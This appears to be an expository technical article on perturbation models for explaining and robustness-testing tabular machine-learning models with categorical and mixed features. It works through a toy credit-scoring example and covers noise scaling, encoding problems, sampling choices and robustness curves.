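# Perturbation models for explaining and testing models with categorical and mixed features

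## What a perturbation model is and what it is used for

In a perturbation method, an analyst changes an input that a trained machine-learning model has already scored, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. This needs no access to the model's internals. Many tools for explaining opaque models work this way, as do many robustness tests. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that simulate the absence of some features and record how the model's behaviour changes.

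What analysts learn depends on how they change the inputs. They usually perturb numeric features by adding Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. But many business and medical tables also contain categorical features, such as occupation or housing status, where this method doesn't work because adding 0.1 to a category has no meaning.

A toy credit model illustrates the problem. Let z be an applicant's debt, standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model computes a score s = −1 + 0.8z + h, where h is 0 for someone who owns a home, 0.7 for someone who rents and 1.5 for other housing. The probability of default is then p = 1/(1+exp(−s)). 60% of applicants own, 35% rent and 5% have other housing. The lender refuses anyone with p above 0.5.

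One applicant owns a home and has a standardized debt of z = 0.5. Her default probability p is 0.354, so she gets the loan. With the same debt, p would be 0.525 if she rented and 0.711 with other housing, so any change of housing would reverse the decision. If her housing stayed the same, her debt would have to rise by three quarters of a standard deviation for p to reach 0.5.

How stable the approval looks depends on how the analyst changes the applicant's data, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to her debt almost never overturns the approval, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 overturns it in 6.7% of the changed copies. If the analyst leaves debt alone and redraws housing from the overall shares, the model refuses 40% of the copies. If all three kinds of housing are equally likely, it refuses 67%.

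### What the distribution has to settle

A perturbation model is a probability distribution q(x̃ | x) over changed inputs x̃, given an original input x. Defining one requires choosing which features change, how far they move, whether they move together, and which values they can take. The budget is the allowed size of a change, for instance a fraction of a standard deviation or a number of altered fields.

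*Identifiable Energy-based Representations* (2021), a paper on estimating causal effects, perturbs each feature independently, with the same probability for all. A continuous feature selected for change receives noise from a standard normal distribution, while a selected categorical feature receives a level drawn uniformly from all its levels. A perturbed feature can therefore take any real number or any of its levels, depending on its type.

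Each of those choices is debatable for the loan applicant. Debt would typically move by a whole standard deviation, which is a lot. The housing category "other" would be drawn as often as "own", though only one applicant in twenty has it. Someone who sells a house and starts renting usually pays off a mortgage at the same time, so changing housing and debt independently misses a real link between them. Because the uniform draw can return the original category, using a fair coin to decide whether to redraw housing would change it in only a third of the copies. These problems don't make the distribution wrong for its designers' purpose, but they do mean that "we perturbed the inputs" is a very incomplete description of an experiment.

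### Kinds of feature, and what comes out of the analysis

A numeric feature is measured on a scale where differences have meaning. It may be continuous, like debt, or restricted to whole numbers, like a count of late payments. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, round the noisy values of whole-number features to keep the data valid. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, do the same, but note that rounding removes noise smaller than 0.5, so they had to increase the noise on these features to change them at all.

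A categorical feature, such as housing status, takes one of a finite set of levels with no given order or distance. Mixed data contain both numeric and categorical features. Ordered features, such as a rating of poor, fair or good, fall between numeric and categorical because their levels have a rank but no given distance. An analyst can allow moves only between neighbouring levels, but treating the ranks as measurements adds the assumption that the levels are evenly spaced.

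Number codes can misrepresent how similar categories are. The Taiwanese credit-card data that Prakash and colleagues used coded education as 1 for graduate school, 2 for university, 3 for high school and 4 for others. The first three look like a scale, and the default rate rises along it from 20% to 23% to 26%, but it drops to 8% for "others". Noise added to the code would make high school and "others" near neighbours, even though their default rates are the furthest apart.

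Most models cannot take a word as input, so practitioners commonly use one-hot encoding, which turns a category with K levels into K columns, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. For housing with three levels, owning becomes (1, 0, 0) and renting (0, 1, 0). Because the columns look numeric, software will add noise to them and produce values such as (0.9, 0.2, −0.1), which don't represent any kind of housing. *BASED-XAI* (2022), a study of how to test explanations by altering features, therefore has two rules for categories: a changed category must end on a valid level, and the scores of its one-hot columns are added up to give a single score for the feature. Replacing each column with its median can also break the first rule. If no kind of housing covered more than half of the applicants, the result would be (0, 0, 0), which is not a valid level.

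Perturbation experiments produce two kinds of result. The first is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to a model's output. On the scale of s, the applicant's debt contributes +0.4 relative to the average applicant, and owning a home contributes −0.32, because the average value of h is 0.32. Relative to a renter, owning contributes −0.7. Both figures for owning are correct, but they assume different baselines. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method makes assumptions of this kind and that a study should report them along with the scores.

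A sensitivity measure quantifies how much an output or an explanation changes when inputs change. Prakash and colleagues take the root mean square of the change in prediction over many perturbed copies of a record, then average over records. When only the loan applicant's housing is redrawn, this root mean square is 0.13 if levels are drawn in proportion to their overall shares and 0.23 if all levels are equally likely. So a sensitivity score can't be compared with others unless its perturbation model is reported.

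### The questions a perturbation can serve

Often the analyst wants to know what the model does near x. A common approach, of which LIME is the best-known example, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. The copies must lie in the region where the explanation is meant to hold. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes the distribution that supplies the copies for fitting from the one that supplies the test cases, and argues that no single neighbourhood suits every purpose. Explaining how the model treats plausible applicants requires different inputs from explaining how it responds to hypothetical changes to one of them.

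A perturbation model can also be used to measure what the model loses when a feature is hidden. The replacement value then represents not knowing the original, so it should reveal as little about the original as possible instead of staying close to it. Covert and colleagues list several ways to hide a feature, including replacing it with zero or another default, averaging over random draws, and training separate models without it. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, use the same operation. If the analyst hides the applicant's housing by averaging over the three levels in proportion to their overall shares, her default probability rises from 0.354 to 0.432, so knowing that she owns a home lowered it by 0.078. If the three levels are weighted equally, the reduction is 0.176.

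Testing the stability of explanations also requires small changes. The test compares the explanation of x with the explanation of x̃, and a large difference counts against the method. This is fair only if the model treats the two inputs in nearly the same way. Changing the applicant to a renter reverses the decision, for example, so an explanation that stayed the same would be suspicious. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality and sorts the measures into 41 groups. It lists continuity, roughly the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations, as one of seven qualities.

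A perturbation model can also simulate realistic input errors, such as a mistyped debt, an outdated address, or a wrong menu selection by a clerk. It should reproduce the errors that actually occur, at their actual rates. Levene and Harris add noise only to numeric features because, they argue, changing a category such as gender would "completely alter the meaning of the data item". That worry is reasonable if the aim is a small change, but less convincing for data errors, because databases do contain wrong codes and a test that never changes a code cannot show how they affect the model.

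Leaving categorical features out of the perturbation can also change how models compare. Prakash and colleagues tested a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network on the Taiwanese data. When they added small noise to the numeric features alone, the trees and the neural network were about equally volatile. When they also changed sex, education and marital status, the neural network was the most volatile of the three because it gave those features more weight.

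An adversary succeeds if any input they can reach gives the desired result, however rare that input would be by chance, so the set of reachable inputs matters and their probabilities don't. For example, an applicant with the same debt but other housing is refused at 0.711. To get the loan, he could understate his debt by more than 1.1 standard deviations, or he could make the single change of falsely ticking "own". Most existing attacks would miss the second option. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, nearly all the attacks targeted numeric features and largely ignored categorical ones. On one data set with seven features of each kind, two standard attacks on neural networks altered 99% of the numeric features and none of the categorical ones.

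When the explanation is a simpler model, no single distribution can serve all these purposes in general. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular explanation methods all approximate the complex model with a linear one and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Its "no free lunch" theorem shows that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of that kind could achieve over all inputs. When d is zero, the theorem sets no lower limit on the error. This is the case for a linear explanation of the loan score s, which is itself a plain sum, but not for a linear explanation of the probability p, which is a curve.

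Their experiments on how to judge explanations showed the same trade-off. When they tested explanations by setting features to zero, LIME and four other methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the best were Vanilla Gradients, which takes the model's slope at the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages that slope over noisy copies of the input. So which methods did best depended largely on the perturbation used in the test. They used only data sets with continuous features, and they say that none of the eight methods makes general changes to discrete inputs. The theorem still applies to mixed data, but their advice on which method to pick does not extend to it.

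### Marginal sampling, conditional sampling and impossible inputs

When replacing a feature's value, the analyst must decide whether the new value should depend on the other features. Marginal sampling draws the value from the feature's overall distribution. Conditional sampling draws it from the feature's distribution given the features left unchanged. For example, marginal sampling of housing gives 60% owners, 35% renters and 5% others, whatever the applicant's debt. If applicants with heavy debt mostly rented, conditional sampling would return "rent" more often for them. The two methods are equivalent when the features are independent.

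Whether marginal or conditional sampling is better has been disputed, and in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that it depends on the application. They trained a model of loan default on data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal sampling. Conditional sampling spreads credit over correlated features, including some that the model hardly uses, and changing those barely affects the prediction. On gene data, where the aim was to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that drove a simulated drug response, conditional sampling found more of the right genes. The loan result was close to guaranteed, since for a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change in score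 from setting a feature to its average. Still, the loan test is the right measure for an applicant who wants to know what would change this lender's prediction.

Marginal sampling is known to produce off-distribution inputs, which are perturbed inputs unlike anything in the data. Suppose a bicycle-rental table has one field for whether the day is a working day and another for whether it is a Sunday. Ignoring public holidays, five days in seven are working days and one in seven is a Sunday, so drawing the two fields separately gives a working day that is also a Sunday in 5 of every 49 copies, about 10%. Conditional sampling never produces this combination. Prakash and colleagues, who discuss this pair of fields, avoid the problem by allowing only combinations of categories that occur in the training data.

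Burger distinguishes inputs that are merely unusual from inputs that are impossible. Passing a check for one is little evidence of passing a check for the other. In census data, Gaussian noise on five numeric features broke physical limits in about 73% of the generated records, mostly by making capital gains or losses negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between the features did no better. LIME's own sampler, run on a mixed set of six features from the same data, broke those limits in only 0.2% of records, but a detector flagged 36% of its records as unusual, compared with 10% of real ones.

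Training does nothing to make a model's output sensible on off-distribution inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that common neural classifiers for tables and images are badly calibrated under the perturbations that explanation methods use, meaning that their predicted probabilities no longer match how often they are right. An attribution computed from such outputs may describe the model's behaviour on inputs that make no sense. This is a serious fault in an explanation given to a real applicant, but not in a security test, because an attacker can submit inputs unlike the training data, such as a working Sunday if the booking form accepts one.

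## Gaussian noise with fixed variance for numeric features

The usual Gaussian noise for a numeric feature follows this formula:

x̃_j = x_j + b σ_j ε_j

Here x_j is the value of feature j, σ_j is its standard deviation across the data, b is the budget, and ε_j is a new random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses this formula to test how stable explanations of tabular models are. The *Robustness* documentation page for PiML, a model-testing toolbox, gives it as the default. One family of robustness certificates is also based on this kind of noise.

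The factor σ_j scales the noise to each feature's spread, so the choice of units doesn't matter. Suppose debt has a standard deviation of $10,000 and age has a standard deviation of 12 years. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both columns would typically change ages by about a year and debts by about a dollar. With noise scaled by σ_j and b = 0.1, ages typically change by about 1.2 years and debts by about $1,000, whether debt is recorded in dollars or cents.

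The drawback is that the amount of noise added to an applicant's data depends on who else is in the dataset and which records the analyst uses to estimate σ_j. Mikriukov and colleagues estimate it on whichever part of the data they are perturbing. Their smallest test set has 51 records, and a standard deviation estimated from 51 normally distributed values is typically off by about 10%. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), a protocol for testing language models used as judges, estimates the spread on the clean training data and keeps it fixed.

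### What small noise measures

Over a short enough range, a smooth model is nearly a straight line. If g_j is the slope of the output f with respect to feature j, then

f(x̃) ≈ f(x) + b (g_1σ_1ε_1 + … + g_dσ_dε_d)

The draws are independent and each has variance 1, so the variances of the terms add up:

Var f(x̃) ≈ b² (g_1²σ_1² + … + g_d²σ_d²)

With a single feature and a linear approximation of the model, the output variance is the noise variance times the squared slope. Measurement scientists call this the law of propagation of uncertainty (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2023). When the linear approximation is too rough, analysts can simulate many draws instead, as described in *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008).

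For the loan applicant, the slope of p with respect to debt is 0.8 × p × (1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.354 × 0.646 = 0.183. Multiplying this slope by the noise level b, in standard deviations, estimates how much the noise moves p. At b = 0.1 the estimate is about 0.018, and this matches the true figure. At b = 0.5 the estimate is 0.092 and the true figure is 0.089. At b = 1 the estimate is 0.183 and the true figure is 0.166, and the average of p over the copies rises from 0.354 to 0.371 because the curve bends upwards at that point.

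For a smooth model, a test with small noise measures the slope. This is useful when the analyst can't see inside the model, but it doesn't show how the model behaves further from the original input.

### Models with jumps

The output of a decision tree, or of a forest or boosted ensemble of trees, is constant between jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the small-noise formula predicts no response.

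Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a tree that gives p = 0.30 for debts up to z = 0.6 and p = 0.45 above. The applicant, at z = 0.5, sits just below the jump. The standard deviation of p over her perturbed copies is then:

| Noise b | Smooth loan model | Tree with a jump at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.075 |

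The tree looks perfectly stable at the lowest noise level, three times as volatile as the smooth model at the next, and less volatile after that. Prakash and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Taiwanese credit data. When they perturbed only the numeric features, the boosted trees were the most volatile of their three models at low noise levels, but the neural network's volatility rose faster as the noise grew and caught up at about 5% of a standard deviation. They traced much of the trees' volatility to a jagged response to one of the monthly bill amounts.

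One advantage of jumps is that the analyst knows exactly where they are. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, use all the thresholds in a tree or forest to divide the input space into boxes within which the predicted label is constant. They integrate the noise distribution over each box that has the original label, then add the results to get the probability that noise leaves the label unchanged. The toy tree has two boxes, and at b = 0.1 the applicant stays in hers with probability 84%.

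The number of boxes is a product over features, so it grows quickly as features are added. For a forest of five shallow trees on images shrunk to 25 pixels, Schweimer and Scher counted between about 5,700 and 48,000 boxes per input, and each calculation took between 2.5 and 15 minutes. Ignoring boxes far from the input cut the time to between 1 and 99 seconds, with an error of at most one percentage point. On single trees with up to 100 features, their method and plain random sampling with a million draws per input gave almost identical answers. Sampling is therefore good enough for most purposes, provided that the analyst doesn't infer stability from noise too small to reach a jump.

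### Skewed, bounded and whole-number columns

The normal distribution is symmetric, has no upper or lower limit, and can produce any fraction. Many columns have none of these properties.

PiML's documentation illustrates skew with a column of ten values: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. The three large values account for almost all of its standard deviation of about 19. With b = 0.1, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of 1.9. That is small relative to 50, but it pushes an entry of 1 below zero in 30% of copies, so no single b suits both the small and the large values.

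PiML's remedy is to perturb ranks. It converts each value to its quantile, adds uniform noise, rounds to the nearest available quantile and converts back, so the result is always a value that occurs in the data. But a small change in rank can change the value a lot. In PiML's example, noise of 0.12 moves a 3 from quantile 0.7 to quantile 0.8, where the value is 40. That may be acceptable for studying how the model treats neighbouring customers, but it would be a poor imitation of measurement error. For amounts of money, adding noise to the logarithm is often more suitable, since it changes every amount by a similar percentage and can't make a positive amount negative. Zeros then need separate treatment.

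Symmetry can also fail because errors go mostly in one direction. If applicants sometimes forget a loan but never invent one, true debt is never below recorded debt. If noise with b = 0.5 only raised debt, it would overturn the loan applicant's approval in 13.4% of copies instead of 6.7%. Schweimer and Scher tried one-sided noise on measurements of iris flowers, using exponential and chi-squared distributions for two of the four features. Several flowers then had a robustness of exactly 1 because the noise could not move them back across any threshold, whereas Gaussian noise would always leave some chance of a changed prediction.

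When noise pushes a value out of range, Prakash and colleagues clip it to the feature's minimum or maximum in the data, which distorts the noise near the limits. If a record is already at the minimum, half of its copies don't change, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 58% of its nominal size, and the copies are on average 0.4bσ_j too high. Redrawing until the value falls in range avoids the repeated values at the limit but still shifts the average away from it.

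Rounding has a stronger side effect on whole-number columns because it removes any noise smaller than 0.5 in either direction. Take a count of late payments with a standard deviation of 1. At b = 0.1, the count changes only if the noise is more than five of its own standard deviations from zero. This happens in fewer than one in a million copies, so rounding with a budget this small in effect holds the column fixed. The count changes in 4.6% of copies at b = 0.25 and in 32% at b = 0.5.

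Prakash and colleagues inflated the noise on whole-number columns, so their nominal budget of 5% was actually more than 5% for those columns. One of them, the most recent payment status, was among the three most important features for both their linear model and their boosted trees. Their scores therefore depend partly on how much they inflated the noise.

### Equal noise in dense and sparse regions

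The standard formula adds noise with the same variance to every record, but the noise in real instruments often varies. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) gives the example of a temperature sensor whose noise differs between high and low temperatures, and lets each record have its own noise distribution.

Prakash and colleagues adjust the noise for a different reason. In a crowded part of a column, a given step passes many other records, while in a sparse tail it passes few. Their adaptive noise is smaller in the first case and larger in the second. They sort the feature into quantile buckets, compute the standard deviation within each bucket and smooth these figures with a rolling mean. If s_q is the result for bucket q, a record i in that bucket gets the noise scale

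σ̃_ij = σ_j × s_q / min(max(s_q), σ_j)

in place of σ_j, where max(s_q) is the largest value over all the buckets. Suppose a balance column has an overall standard deviation of $1,000, a spread of $50 in its most crowded bucket and one of $2,500 in its top bucket. The denominator is then $1,000, so each record simply gets the spread of its own bucket. If the largest spread were only $400, the denominator would be $400. Records in the widest bucket would get the full $1,000, and those in the crowded one $125. This second case matters for evenly spread columns, where every bucket is narrow and the bucket spreads alone would make the noise far too small.

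The choice between raw and adaptive noise affects which features appear to cause instability. When Prakash and colleagues looked for the source of the boosted trees' instability at a 2% budget, a bill amount ranked first under raw noise and the latest payment status ranked first under adaptive noise. Neither result is wrong, but adaptive noise makes sense mainly when the perturbed copies represent similar customers. It isn't justified as a model of recording errors, because a clerk doesn't type a balance more accurately when many other customers have a similar one.

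### Correlated columns

Independent noise perturbs each feature separately, even when the features are correlated. Suppose the lender splits debt into two monthly figures, each with a weight of 0.4, instead of one figure with a weight of 0.8. The two figures carry nearly the same information, with a correlation of 0.9. With b = 0.1 and independent noise, p moves by 0.013, compared with 0.018 when there was one column. The model looks 29% more stable because the errors in the two columns partly cancel. If the noise has the same correlation as the data, p moves by 0.018, almost the same as with one column.

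The general formula replaces the sum of squares with gᵀΣg, where g is the vector of slopes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved a corresponding result for classification decisions. For a linear classifier with weights w, they divided the amount of Gaussian noise needed to change the label with a given small probability by the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Up to constants that depend on the chosen probability, this ratio is ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ when the noise has total variance 1. For independent, equal noise on d features the ratio is √d, so with 100 features random noise must be roughly ten times as large as the smallest change that alters the label. If the noise is concentrated in the direction of w, the ratio falls to about 1.

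Prakash and colleagues generate correlated noise by drawing all the ε_j together from a normal distribution with the correlation matrix of the data. They compared it with independent noise on the Taiwanese data at a 5% budget, perturbing only the numeric features. Higher scores mean larger changes in the prediction:

| Model | Raw, correlated | Raw, independent | Adaptive, correlated | Adaptive, independent |
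|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 | 0.139 |

Correlated raw noise gives scores 12% to 17% higher than independent raw noise. Prakash and colleagues explain this the way the split debt example does. The data contain groups of highly correlated columns, such as the six monthly bills, and a model spreads importance over the whole group. Correlated noise moves the group in one direction, while independent changes can offset each other. The models keep the same order with either kind of noise. Switching from raw to adaptive noise changes the scores much more, cutting them by about 70% at the same nominal budget. The paper doesn't state the scale of the scores, so only comparisons within the table are informative.

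Correlated noise doesn't always produce the larger response. If the lender's model used the difference between the two debts, with weights of 0.4 and −0.4, correlated noise would largely cancel and independent noise would move the score s about three times as much. The effect also varies between data sets. When Scher and Trügler replaced independent noise with noise from random covariance matrices of the same total variance, the robustness of individual predictions changed noticeably for the iris flowers and very little for a set of radar measurements with 32 continuous features.

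Neighbouring columns in a spectrum are so closely related that changing one alone makes little physical sense. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) studied a program that infers quantities such as the amount of water from a spectrum. Perturbing one wavelength bin at a time gave a response 2.6 times as large as the program's sampling error. The paper's alternative gave a response 7.3 times as large as that error, and the program could fit the resulting spectra much better. Response maps made at different noise levels also agreed less with each other when bins were perturbed one at a time, with a mean correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.69 for the alternative.

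How the noise should be correlated depends on what it is meant to simulate. For plausible neighbours, the data's own correlations are a reasonable choice, at least where the relationships are roughly linear, though Burger's census experiment showed that they don't prevent impossible values. For errors, the analyst needs to know how the errors are correlated. The data's correlation matrix doesn't show this, because it describes how customers differ from one another. Two thermometers in the same room, for example, give highly correlated readings, but their errors may be unrelated.

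### Robustness curves

Everything so far has concerned how far the prediction moves. Levene and Harris ask how much accuracy a neural network loses. They add noise to the test set and compute the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the true outcomes and the predictions on the noisy inputs. For classification they use the Brier score, which applies the same idea to predicted probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. Because the noise is random, so is the error. Levene and Harris call a network θ-robust at significance level α if its error stays at or below θ with probability at least 1 − α. The measure they report is the smallest such θ:

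ρ(b, α) = min θ such that P(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

A smaller value means a more robust network. They estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, perturbing the test set many times, computing the error each time, and taking the level that the errors exceed in only a fraction α = 0.05 of the runs.

The guarantee is limited because the error is already an average over the test set, so a network that fails badly for the same few people in every run can still have a low θ. In a large test set, the random parts also average out, leaving θ barely above the mean error.

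Levene and Harris also vary the probability that each numeric value receives noise (the "perturb or not" probability), trying 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Perturbing a quarter of the values cuts the average noise variance to a quarter, so under the small-noise formula it should take twice the noise level to have the same effect on error. On a breast cancer data set, the error bound reaches twice the baseline at a noise level of b = 0.303 when every value receives noise. The formula then predicts 0.350, 0.428 and 0.606 for probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and their fitted curves give 0.351, 0.433 and 0.605. The prediction fails on images of handwritten digits, where the formula gives 0.305 for a probability of 0.25 and the fitted curve gives 0.465. The digit network is therefore far from linear over that range.

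They run b from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and plot θ divided by the error without noise. To each of these robustness curves they fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

y(b) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−k(b − c)))

The parameters d and a are the lower and upper limits, k sets the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. Levene and Harris divide the curve into stages. At first the error hardly grows, because the network is nearly linear over small distances. Past a "knee" it rises quickly, then levels off once the noise overwhelms the signal.

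The fits are very close, but the fitted parameters aren't necessarily meaningful. For a data set on cancer deaths, the fitted upper limit of 242 times the baseline error is an extrapolation, since the curve reaches only about 94 times the baseline error by b = 1.

With noise on every numeric value, the five data sets compare as follows. The overall index in the last column is Levene and Harris's summary of robustness, in which higher is better:

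| Data set | Inputs perturbed | Noise b at which error doubles | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | at most 9 of 28 | not reached (1.94 times at b = 1) | 0.28 |
| Breast cancer | 30 of 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 of 784 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Flu vaccination | 1 of 1 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Cancer deaths | 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The curves for the two networks aren't directly comparable, because the breast cancer network received noise on every input and the heart disease network on less than a third. Measured by the doubling point, the heart disease network is much more robust, but 19 of its 28 inputs are categorical, and Levene and Harris held those fixed on principle, a choice that other researchers dispute. If the breast cancer network had received noise on only a random third of its values, the small-noise formula suggests that its error would have doubled at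 about b = 0.53.

Dividing by the baseline error adds a second distortion by making accurate models look less robust. The breast cancer network starts from a Brier score of 0.020 and the heart disease network from 0.106, so it takes far less added error to double the breast cancer network's score. Multiplying the curves back by their baselines gives a rise at b = 1 of 0.085 for breast cancer and 0.099 for heart disease. The heart disease network had looked sturdier, but its error rose slightly more, even though at most nine of its inputs received noise.

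The overall index is even less informative. To compute it, Levene and Harris rescale every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and then measure how often each lies below the others. The index therefore reflects how the damage is distributed across noise levels, but not how large it is. It ranks the cancer deaths network as the most robust of the five, although that network's error doubles at the lowest noise level of all. This happens because the network's curve has such a high extrapolated ceiling that even a large multiple of the baseline error is a small fraction of it. The index also moves breast cancer ahead of heart disease. The raw curves, shown with the baseline errors, are more informative than the index.

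### Choosing the size of the noise

If the noise represents measurement error, the analyst should base its size on how accurately the feature was measured. The spread σ_j between people is a poor substitute. Applicants' ages vary by more than a decade, but a lender that checks passports knows them almost exactly. A self-reported income, however, may be wrong by a large fraction of the spread in incomes.

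JCGM (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, explains how to get a standard deviation from the available information. For repeated readings of the same quantity, it is the standard deviation of those readings, divided by √n if the model receives the average of n readings. Ten readings determine this estimate only to within about 24%, and fifty to within 10%. If a specification quotes a 95% interval of ±a, the standard deviation is a/1.96. If it gives only limits of ±a that the error should never exceed, the guide treats all values between them as equally likely, which gives a/√3. Uniform noise is then a better choice than Gaussian noise because it stays within the limits.

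Suppose a credit bureau says that its debt figures are accurate to within $2,000, and debts have a standard deviation of $10,000. If the $2,000 is a firm limit, the error has a standard deviation of $1,155, so b = 0.115 and the applicant's default probability moves by about 0.021. If it describes a 95% interval, b = 0.102 and the probability moves by 0.019. The choice between these readings hardly matters here. It matters more that the figures exclude blunders such as a missing digit, which JCGM says measures of uncertainty are not meant to cover. Blunders need a separate perturbation model with rare but large changes.

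Scher and Trügler's study of fog at Graz airport based the noise on estimates of the input errors. Their neural network uses ten weather variables from a published reconstruction of past weather to predict whether visibility will fall below 10 km. The reconstruction includes ten alternative versions of each hour, all consistent with the observations. Scher and Trügler used these to compute a separate covariance matrix for every hour, which set both the size of the noise and its correlations. Ten versions give only a rough estimate of a ten-by-ten matrix, but the results can still be read as the probability that a prediction would change under the known uncertainty in its inputs. That probability was close to zero for most predictions and never above one half.

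When the errors are unknown, the usual approach is to sweep b over a range and report the whole curve. PiML's test plots performance against noise level, with ten repetitions at each level. *Noise-Response Calibration* uses a fixed schedule from mild to strong noise under two covariance structures, and warns that a pass applies only to the noise family used. For the loan applicant, the approval is overturned in 0.1% of copies at b = 0.25, 6.7% at b = 0.5 and 23% at b = 1, so an analyst who picked one level after seeing the results could make the decision look firm or fragile. The choice of level can also change which model looks more stable, since the toy tree is more volatile than the smooth model at b = 0.1 but less volatile at b = 0.5.

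## Replacing the values of categorical features

Before software can add Gaussian noise to a category, it has to turn the category into numbers. Three common ways to do this are one-hot columns, integer codes and learned embeddings, and noise causes a different problem in each.

### Noise on encoded categories

Suppose an analyst treats the three one-hot housing columns as ordinary numeric columns and adds noise with b = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.048 in the "rent" column and 0.022 in the "other" column, and it moves the loan applicant's default probability by about 0.011. The same budget applied to her debt moved the probability by 0.018, so housing looks less important than debt, even though any real change of housing raises her probability by at least 0.17 and reverses the decision. A decision tree wouldn't respond to this noise, because trees usually split a one-hot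 column at 0.5, which is at least ten standard deviations from the column's values of 0 and 1.

Larger noise does cross the splits, but it often produces impossible combinations of categories. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every column and values above 0.5 count as membership in the tree, 11% of the applicant's copies would have no kind of housing and 25% would have two or three.

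Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, count a set of one-hot columns as invalid if it contains a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active level, or none. The last condition doesn't apply to encodings that drop one column and use all zeros for the dropped level. They attacked a network traffic classifier that used two numeric and two categorical features. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the predictions by putting values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues repaired its outputs by setting the highest column in each group to 1 and the rest to 0, the figure fell to 42.9%.

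Valid inputs can still make strong attacks. A2PM, which lets the user specify the categorical features and their combinations, changed 89.2% of the predictions. Silva and colleagues also tried keeping the invalid inputs and discounting them for their distance from the originals, which cut HopSkipJump's 81.8% to 0.12%. The model then scored 83 out of 100 for robustness, or "very robust", compared with 65 in the tests with valid inputs. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because A2PM counted only towards the lower one. Even so, a test that uses invalid inputs can make a model look much too fragile or much too robust, depending on how the analyst scores them.

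If the loan applicant's three columns receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the repair selects the column with the highest value, she remains an owner in practically every copy. At 0.5, her housing changes in 13% of copies, with renting and other housing equally likely. Equal noise followed by this repair therefore replaces her housing with a random other level at a rate that the analyst never chose, and it is simpler to choose that rate directly.

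Integer codes create a false order among categories. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) describes this encoding, also called ordinal or label encoding, as mapping n categories to whole numbers, typically 0 to n − 1. Suppose an applicant owns her home, and the codes are 0 for "own", 1 for "rent" and 2 for "other". If the analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, rounds, and clips to the valid range, her housing status changes to "rent" in 15.7% of copies and to "other" in 0.1%. If the software numbers the levels alphabetically instead, "own" becomes 1, and her status changes to each of the other levels in 15.9% of copies. This change in numbering doubles the share of copies that the lender refuses, from 16% to 32%.

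Some tools ignore the order of the codes and draw a new code at random. The function in *alibi_detect.utils.tensorflow.perturbation*, part of Seldon's library for monitoring models, replaces codes at a chosen rate with values from a chosen range. The default range is 0 to 255, so a user whose housing feature has three categories has to narrow it, or nearly every replacement will be a code that matches no category.

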